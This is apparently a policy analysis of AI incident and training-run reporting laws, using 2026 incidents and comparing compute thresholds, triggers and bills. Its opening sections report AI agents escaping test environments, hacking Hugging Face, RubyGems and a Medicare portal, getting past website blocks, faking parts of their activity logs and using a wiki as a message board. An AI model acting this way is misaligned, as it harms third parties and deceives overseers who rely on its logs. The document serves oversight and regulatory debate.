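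The Medicare case has the best-documented delay, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got around blocks on a statistics website and retrieved files that were not public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for OpenAI's email to the agency. In Australian time the breach happened early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days.

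For up to 54 of those 83 days, nobody seems to have known about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

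The notice went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They found it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the notice was sent.

A legal deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened only the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after discovering it. A 15-day deadline like California's, running from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, a law would have had to make the company monitor its agents more closely. The government caused the last nine days of delay, and a faster report to the same inbox would not have removed them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's systems had also missed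 the breach and wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The table can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because it contains only those that came to light. It also leaves out several known incidents, including a fourth Anthropic case, incidents at Meta and six cases of misbehaving models that OpenAI published on 16 September. OpenAI may appear so often because its agents misbehave more, because it looked harder, or because outside researchers happened to study it.

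### Which duties would have required a report

California's incident-reporting duty had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the duty was meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" were tracked and dealt with promptly. But Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026).

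The law's four categories explain his answer. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that three of them apply only after serious harm, such as a death or injury.

It is less clear whether the remaining category, deception of the developer by a model, applied. Some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. A stricter official might therefore have applied the category. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI doubts that a developer can judge that with any confidence.

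There is no public sign that California's duty has produced even one incident report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027, so some could have been filed. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of internal-use risk, whether or not any harm occurs, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state may well have received these, but LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns from them by assessing less.

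Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident in Europe depends on how one reads the law. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report "serious incidents", but its definition comes from rules written for finished AI products. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI concludes that only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers generally take "property" in this definition to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged nothing physical, so on this reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

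The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed both include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model. Neither text binds the courts, but LawAI finds the broad reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform regulators of serious risks, and a purely physical test would defeat that purpose.

Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI thinks their involvement is the clearest basis for applying the Act to the incident. The Act might not cover an attack by unreleased models alone.

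OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office but not the RubyGems incident, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. A company that is unsure whether the law applies can therefore report an incident that is already public and leave out one that nobody has yet traced to it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*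 (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The same wording would seem to exclude the Medicare breach, which OpenAI described as part of an internal evaluation. In late November the bill was still in committee.

Such exclusions are sensible because developers regularly attack their own models to find faults, and a law that made them report every successful attack would discourage testing and overwhelm the agency with routine results. But the exclusion is too broad when it depends on where an incident began. If it covered only effects that stayed inside the test environment, companies could still test in private but would have to report once an agent reached someone else's computer.

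If CIRCIA's rule had been in force, it would have placed the reporting duty on the victim. Hugging Face might have qualified as a large enough information technology company, and it could have reported an automated attack, but not whose agents were responsible, because it did not yet know.

California is now reconsidering its threshold. In an order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential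 information. This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents, but perhaps not the one involving the German wiki, which the agents used as a message board.

LawAI's broader proposal would have developers report whenever a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack or escapes their controls, whether or not harm follows. Companies can observe these events, so they would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before deciding whether to file.

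### Would notice of the training run have helped?

All the duties in the last few pages concern incidents. Deciding whether the events of 2026 also support reporting large training runs requires a separate test. Suppose the 2024 BIS proposal had become law and OpenAI had told the bureau about the internal model before or during its training.

LawAI notes that no public information confirms whether the internal model's training used more than 10^26 FLOP. If it did not, that proposal would not have required OpenAI to report anything about the model.

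If it did, the bureau would have known that a large model was coming and could have asked about security and red-teaming. OpenAI could not have warned the bureau about the flaw that let the agents out, because nobody had discovered it. The supposedly isolated test environment was connected to the outside through an internal service for fetching software, and a good official might have asked why. That question could have prevented the breach, but only if OpenAI had then changed its system voluntarily, because a reporting duty gives an authority no power to order changes.

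A register of large models might also have sped up the search for the attacker. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, an authority with such a register could have telephoned each developer on it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July anyway, so the register could have saved at most four days. It would have mattered even less at RubyGems, where hundreds of the packages already had "oai" in their names or as their author, a clue anyone could have followed without knowing how much computation OpenAI had used. In the Medicare breach, a notice about training would not have made OpenAI search its old logs any sooner.

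An incident report in May would more plausibly have made a difference than any report triggered by a FLOP count, because fewer steps would have separated it from a useful response. At RubyGems, OpenAI's agents used a software library to reach the internet, and in July its agents got out through a service that fetched software. If OpenAI had recognised the first event at the time and reported it within 15 days, officials would have known of a similar problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though someone would still have had to act on the warning. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it is not clear that this included RubyGems.

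I read the 2026 record as strong evidence for reporting incidents that involve unreleased models, and as weak evidence for reporting training runs.

The incidents give an authority a reason to know which powerful models a company has internally, since such models can now affect outsiders before release. But nobody could have learned from a notice of a model's size alone that its agents were escaping. Regular reports on how a company uses and contains its internal models would be more useful, and LawAI recommends that California require them in place of the current summaries.

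### Whether this counts as documented harm

Supporters of waiting can fairly point out that the damage was small. Services Australia found no evidence that anyone had accessed patient records. OpenAI said the RubyGems agents were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Hugging Face attack is also poor evidence of how OpenAI's public products behave, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking.

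Others consider the standard met. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called the Hugging Face incident the first very big example of a model escaping "in a way that actually harmed a third party". RubyGems closed registration to new users for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes once-hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns". Newsom asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) now cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security as part of its background.

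Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants federal regulation instead. A person can accept that the harm is real and still think the 2024 bill was the wrong response.

The Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents count as documented harm in the ordinary sense. Outsiders suffered a loss, the events are on the record, and the developer has confirmed that its agents were responsible. The record has gaps, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Medicare breach is a weaker case, although the government did take the portal offline. None of the incidents came close to the mass casualties that opponents of SB 1047 had in mind.

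I think the lower standard is the reasonable one for a reporting duty, because reporting costs companies far less than a ban or a licence. The harm is also the relevant kind, since it came from advanced models acting outside their developers' control.

Anyone who accepts this but still prefers to wait for harm must account for the delay. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring reporting to begin with the first confirmed break-in by an AI agent. The earliest break-in in the table dates from April 2026, but the public could not attribute any of them to a developer until 21 July, so the duty would have begun about three months late even with the law already in place. If Congress had instead started drafting on 21 July and moved as fast as it did after Bhopal, the first reports would arrive in February 2030. At the pace of CIRCIA, none would have arrived by January 2032.

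## Choosing which training runs must be reported

A legislature that decides not to wait for harm must specify which training runs developers have to report. Almost every law and bill so far does this with a compute threshold, based on the number of operations used in training. This number is useful, even though the operations aren't dangerous in themselves, because the developer knows it at least roughly before the model exists.

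### Why legislators count computation

Ideally a law would apply to models that can do dangerous things. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after the public has started using it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers that delay untenable when the model could cause serious harm or be stolen. Governments therefore use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for what a model can do.

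Researchers have found regularities across many models, called scaling laws, that link training computation to ability. As training computation increases, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. The curve doesn't show which abilities will appear, so Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using computation only as an "initial filter". It should determine which models developers report to officials and examine closely, and the results of those examinations should determine which precautions are necessary.

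Outsiders can also check the figure. Nvidia's A100 chip, introduced in 2020, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year at that rate to reach 10^26. A company that rents out that many chips can confirm roughly how many operations they performed without learning anything about the model's data or design.

Such runs are so expensive that most firms fall outside the rule. Belfield expected governments to deal with five to ten companies, each making one or two frontier runs a year, or five to 20 reports annually. The number has probably grown since 2024.

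### How the counting rule decides who reports

By the usual estimate, 6 × weights × tokens, a company that trains a model with 400 billion weights, all of them active, on 40 trillion tokens uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 4% below 10^26. If it then spends another 10% on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26. A law that counts only pretraining would not cover this model, and a law that counts the later stages would.

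A law could also count the compute used to generate training data and the compute used in abandoned runs. Suppose an earlier model of the same size wrote 10 trillion of the 40 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so this adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the company also abandoned a previous attempt a quarter of the way through, after 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting both. It would have regulators include all the compute a developer uses for technical work on a project, because a developer could otherwise move work into whichever activity the law leaves out.

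| What the rule counts | Running total | Where this rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.96 × 10^26 | Heim and Koessler's proposal |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | California, New York, the federal FRONTIER Act |
| Also text written by another model | 1.14 × 10^26 | Preamble to the EU's AI Act |
| Also abandoned attempts | 1.38 × 10^26 | Casper, Bailey and Schreier's proposal |

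Heim and Koessler give practical reasons for counting only the computation used in pretraining. Research on scaling laws measured pretraining, later stages usually added only about 1% more computation (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The second reason is weaker now because developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024. Even when they wrote the paper, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

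*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a compromise: count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This rule would exempt the model in the example. It would still exempt the model if fine-tuning reached 14%, for a total of 1.09 × 10^26, but would cover it at 16%. The rule gives developers a second threshold to stay just below. It also saves them little work under a reporting duty, because a company that tracks its chip use can add the stages together.

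Counting everything can also push a model over a reporting threshold because of safety work. If three quarters of the later training in the example served only to make the model refuse dangerous requests, the total would exceed the California threshold with that work included but would be 0.984 × 10^26 without it. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done purely to reduce risks to society, provided they justify the exclusion in an itemised report that someone can audit. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw, since much of what developers describe as safety work also makes models more useful. They would accept reasonable estimates elsewhere in the report. The EU already requires something similar. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a company that notifies the Commission of a model must give its estimate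 of the computation and the method behind it.

The rule must also address companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, a company normally becomes the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is one the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

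California's definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold, so a start-up that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it for a week should not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out those words. On one reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model and must report just as the model's original developer must.

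### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Developer-size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
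| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | 10^26 | Over three years: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued 2023, revoked 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video, according to *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission). Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, according to the guidelines themselves (European Commission, 2025). The duty to notify begins at this second threshold.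 Developers may contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

California, New York and Illinois have converged on thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's law first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on such training. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the spending tests and exempts universities in the state when they are doing academic research. According to the California State Assembly, legislators there had meanwhile raised their bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to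 meet opponents' concerns, and removed models below the compute threshold. Illinois uses the same two figures, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would set cumulative tiers of duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to register and pay for a yearly audit, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.

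These figures matter most for companies that spend heavily and earn little. A start-up might train one model above 10^26 operations, spend $3 billion on AI in three years and earn $100 million in total. In California it would have to report serious incidents but not send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York's original spending test and the FRONTIER Act's test for large developers would both have covered it. If the start-up earned nothing, the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier despite the $3 billion, because the bill requires both revenue and spending.

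The biological threshold in the 2023 order was a thousand times lower than the general one. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 2 trillion units of DNA or protein sequence would have exceeded it, using 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The drafters were concerned about small specialised models that might help someone design a pathogen. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all define a frontier model as one with a broad data set and general output, which excludes purely biological models of any size. A legislature that wants reports on those models needs a separate definition as well as a lower threshold.

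### How many models cross the line

Using a database from the research group Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 operations as of the end of December 2024, and no known model above 10^26. Those numbers are certainly too low now, but outsiders cannot easily get exact ones because companies often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model, as with the internal model in the Hugging Face attack.

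The trend gives some idea of the difference between the two thresholds. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training computation at about fourfold a year. At that rate it takes a leading developer

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

to go from 10^25 to 10^26, so a government that picks the American figure instead of the European one hears about the frontier roughly 20 months later. The trend is not a timetable, though. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, and fourfold growth would have taken the largest models past 10^26 by the middle of 2024.

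A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 2,000 times the American threshold, was possible by 2030. If training runs grow anywhere near that much, a duty that began with a handful of companies will cover many models far behind the frontier. This is tolerable if developers only have to file a one-page notice, but it is a much stronger objection to a law that requires audits at the same threshold.

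### Ways for a capable model to escape the count

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would then take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual and that regulators can adjust the threshold. They are less sure whether to raise or lower it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and a growing number of small developers above the threshold are reasons to raise it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise it but not lower it. An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to avoid the problem by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to match, on standard benchmarks,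 a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and legislators replaced the clause.

Whether a compute threshold works depends on what the reports are for. The first company to reach a new capability usually does so with a very large run, which the threshold catches. The threshold can therefore usually give the authority early notice of the capability, even if others match it two years later with less compute. But if the authority wants a list of everyone who has the capability, the threshold will miss those later developers, and it will miss more of them each year.

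Developers can also replace some of the computation used in training with computation used when the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of computation for answering can reduce training computation by a factor of about 100. The estimate carries considerable uncertainty because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this trade-off. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take the trade-off into account.

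Counting the computation a model uses per task is hard in a rule meant to operate before training. The amount depends on how customers run the model, so the same weights would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. An authority could more sensibly keep the training threshold and ask developers on the reporting form how much computation they expect the model to use per task.

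Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can come close to the teacher's abilities using a fraction of the computation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that served as a teacher.

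New York's original law covered distilled models whose computing cost exceeded $5 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--A*, an earlier draft, defined distillation to include training on a larger model's output, which would have included output collected through a rival's public website. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the amendment as aligning New York with California. That description fits the new definition of a frontier model, but the amendment removed the only clause in an enacted American frontier law that dealt with distillation by name.

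The EU's guidelines count the original model's computation as well as the distilled model's, Technology's Legal Edge reports, so a smaller version of a general-purpose model remains covered by the law. This works if one company makes both models, but a company that distils a competitor's model does not know how much computation the competitor used. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators instead assume distillation reduces the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, so that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^26. Because ten is the top of their range, applying that multiplier to every distilled model would cover many harmless ones.

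Freely available models pose the opposite problem, because almost every small developer builds on them. Casper and colleagues would not count the computation used to train these models unless the same developer released the model recently, say within the past six months. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude all the computation it had used up to that point.

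### Staying just under the line

A developer can also avoid reporting by keeping its run just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that this is self-defeating because less computation generally makes a less capable model. That is true for a company at the frontier, which would give up nine tenths of the computation if it stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP while its competitors trained with 10^27. But a company that had planned on 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and give up only about 3%. The threshold will therefore be easiest to avoid for models planned just above it, which are also the ones the authority has least reason to worry about.

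Splitting a run between companies is more troublesome. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies to decide whether a developer is large, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computation that "the person" has used. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues with the same amount. The model has passed 10^26, yet neither company has used that much. A court might well reject the argument that neither is a frontier developer, and a legislature can avoid the dispute by counting affiliates and formal partners as a single developer, as Casper and colleagues do. For the same reason, they would add a separate cost threshold, since a project that looks small by one measure may look large by the other.

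### Capability, designation and size

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A capability test comes closer to what he wanted. The law could require a report from any developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of hacking ability or of knowledge useful for weapons.

If reporting depends on a model's capabilities, someone has to test the model first, and the law has to say who. Requiring every developer in the country to test every model would be far more burdensome than requiring a notice about computation. If only developers of large models must test, the law needs a compute threshold again. Capability works better as a second stage, after a compute threshold has identified which models to test. The AI Act comes close to this, since its legal criterion is whether a model has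 "high-impact capabilities", and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does.

Official designation can fill some of the gaps that a compute threshold leaves. The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so it could cover an unusually capable distilled model. However, officials can designate only models they know about, and they usually need a report or a leak to learn of an internal one. Designation also invites lobbying and litigation over each decision, whereas a developer can apply a numerical threshold without an official's decision.

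A threshold based on the developer's size is the easiest to verify, because large companies already have audited accounts. The American laws use it only to narrow the group of developers that have passed the compute threshold. A legislature could use it alone and require any company that spends more than $1 billion on AI development to report its planned training runs, whatever their size. That would end the arguments over counting FLOP, but it would miss a dangerous model that a small firm built cheaply, and it would produce many reports about unremarkable models. The number of users is another possible measure of size, though nobody knows it before a model is released. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to identify the most widely used models.

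The choice of trigger limits how early a duty can apply. Take Halden again, the invented developer that decides in March 2027 to train a model, starts on 1 September, passes 10^26 FLOP on 29 October, finishes on 30 December and releases the model on 1 May 2028:

| Trigger | Earliest date the duty could apply to Halden |
|---|---|
| Developer's AI spending | Before March 2027, if it has already spent enough |
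| Planned computation | March 2027 |
| Training begun with the intention of passing 10^26 | 1 September 2027 |
| Computation actually used | 29 October 2027 |
| Capability test on the finished model | Early 2028 |
| Designation by an official who learns of the model from its release | May 2028 |

Testing unfinished versions of the model would move the capability date up to the autumn, though a reassuring result in October might no longer hold in December. An annual revenue test can delay the date. If Halden's revenue first passed $500 million during 2027, California would not treat it as a large developer until January 2028, after the run had ended. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate on the first day of each month, but would then give a newly qualifying company at least 90 days to register.

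The bill is also unclear about runs in progress. It covers a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that coverage begins early, but it defines the underlying model as one that somebody makes available or uses in commerce. A partly trained model may not meet that definition, so a developer could argue that it has no duties under the bill until it puts the model to use. Adding a phrase about intended computation, like the one in California's law, would settle the point.

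California has asked its Department of Technology to consider each year whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Planned computation does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third, which makes it the best main trigger for a duty that only requires a report. The count should include later training stages, and regulators should be able to designate small models that turn out to be unusually capable. The case for this trigger would be weaker if developers who crossed the threshold had to stop and wait for permission, because each harmless model above it would then be delayed for months.

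## Choosing the point in a model's life at which a report is due

A developer could owe a report when it plans a training run, when it releases the finished model, or at several points in between. The later the report is due, the more the developer can say about what the model does, because it has had more time for testing. But officials have fewer ways to use a late report. By then the developer has built its test environment and promised the model to customers, and its own staff may have been using the model for weeks.

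### From the plan to the threshold

When a company plans a training run, it knows how many chips it will use, where they are, how long the run will take, and who will hold the weights, but it cannot yet say what the model will be able to do. If an authority learns of the plan at this stage, when changes are still easy to make, it can ask how the company will protect the weights. For example, the company could move the run to a more secure site or design a test environment with no outside connection. A small agency could also keep its testers free for the month when the model will be ready.

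Notices of plans are commercially sensitive, since anyone who knows the size and date of a run can guess when the resulting product will appear. They are also unreliable, because companies postpone, shrink and cancel runs. And a company that approves its budget in stages can claim for months that it hasn't decided on a run above the threshold. A legislature could make that claim harder to sustain by tying the duty to something that leaves a record, such as a signed reservation for enough chips to pass the threshold.

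The cluster's logs record the start of training, so requiring a report at this point produces few false alarms. Officials can also ask about security while the weights are still of little use to a thief. But a big run seldom has a single clear start. Developers first train small trial versions, and after a failure they resume from a saved copy, so the law would have to define which start counts.

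If a report is due when a run crosses the threshold, nobody needs to argue about the developer's intentions. But the crossing marks no particular change in the model, and it can come at almost any point in the model's life. On a cluster that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP passes 10^26 on day 29 of 289, while a run of 1.1 × 10^26 passes it three days before the end. If later fine-tuning takes the model over the threshold, customers may already be using it. The EU's rule is therefore better, because the duty begins as soon as the developer knows that the run will cross, or at the crossing if the developer didn't expect it.

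### From the finished model to its release

At the end of training, the developer can test the whole model for the first time, and an authority could ask for the results before anyone relies on the model. The weights are also worth stealing by then, so security is more urgent. But developers fine-tune a model, test it and fine-tune it again, and some keep training it after release. If a report were due at the end of training, a company could put it off by calling the model unfinished.

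The start of a model's use is harder to hide. Developers usually use a new model inside the company before they sell it, for example to write software or run experiments. An official who hears about this in advance can ask which systems the model will be able to reach before anyone gives it access. The 2026 incidents suggest that this is a good time to require a report, because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

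However, a duty to report before a model's first "use" might not cover testing. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach both began in tests, so OpenAI could truthfully have said in either case that it had not yet put the model to use. A safer wording would require the report before anyone first lets the model operate software on its own, whether for testing or for work. Limiting the duty to models with internet access would be a mistake, because OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated.

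Companies make many internal versions of each model, and reports on all of them would overwhelm the agency. It would be enough for companies to file one report for each new model above the threshold and update it if the model's access to outside systems changes.

California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk cover a large developer's risk assessments in general. A model put into internal use the day after one summary could operate for three months before it appears in the next.

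Shortly before release, the developer has its most complete test results and knows which safeguards it will use. Officials could use this information to warn hospitals or power companies, or to give software maintainers time to fix flaws the model can find. Some of this can still happen after release if the model stays on the developer's servers, but nobody can withdraw published weights. A law could reasonably require a month's notice before a company publishes weights and only a few days' notice before it opens a hosted service.

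The American transparency laws do not guarantee officials any time with a report before the model is released. California lets a developer publish its report at the same moment as the model. The FRONTIER Act, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would likewise require the report "before or when" the developer deploys a model. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so outside testers could have the model for months before the report was due.

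President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 concerns an earlier point in a model's life. According to MeriTalk, it tells agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Government testers can then try the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of it. But participation is voluntary, and a developer might offer much less than the 30-day maximum. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory reviews, argued in November that voluntary testing cannot replace them. He added that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to do the government's part.

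### After an incident

An incident report contains evidence that no earlier report can, because something has gone wrong. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but an authority can use it to warn other companies with the same weakness and to ask for logs before anyone deletes them. How soon the authority can act depends on how many days the law allows for reporting, and at least as much on when that period starts and what counts as an incident.

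In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, it would start when the company "becomes aware" of one. Moran's other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 25 June, would start it when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred.

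Starting the deadline at reasonable belief could make a large difference. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it and attributed the delay to validating the facts. Under a deadline of seven days from reasonable belief, the report would have been due 22 days earlier. Moran's bill makes such a short deadline workable by allowing an incomplete first report and later supplements.

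The bill also has a much narrower exception for tests than the Kill Switch Act, which excludes anything that happens inside structured testing. Moran's bill excludes a model's behaviour only if the sole cause was an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. The exception probably would not have applied to the Medicare agent, because nobody had designed its task to make it break in.

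The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require reports when no incident has occurred. A developer would have seven days to report that a model could materially help people attack important software, or help someone who otherwise could not make a biological weapon to do so. It would also have to report a near miss, in which only luck or an outsider had prevented an incident. If a company discovered such a capability in testing, the report would be due even if release were months away. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network welcomed the bill as "a reliable window into powerful AI models", according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

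This is probably the most useful part of the bill, but it has two weaknesses. The duty would cover only models and developers that the Commerce Department had designated, and the department would have 180 days to write the regulations for designating them. The bill also defines dangerous capabilities loosely, so a cautious lawyer might advise reporting nearly every new frontier model, and officials would then have to separate the alarming reports from the routine ones.

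The FRONTIER Act would cover fewer events, but still more than California does. It counts loss of control and unauthorised access to weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires a death or injury in both cases. The bill doesn't define "loss of control". In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post, the Canary Institute interprets the phrase to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, and it wants the bill's sponsors to write that into the text.

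According to the same post, the bill would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier discussion draft. But they would have to state only the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, unless later regulations required more. The Canary Institute also complains that the bill gives no power to demand documents or testimony. An official might learn within three days that a model had escaped but have no way to find out how. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas and inspect records, though only to check whether a company had complied with the reporting duty.

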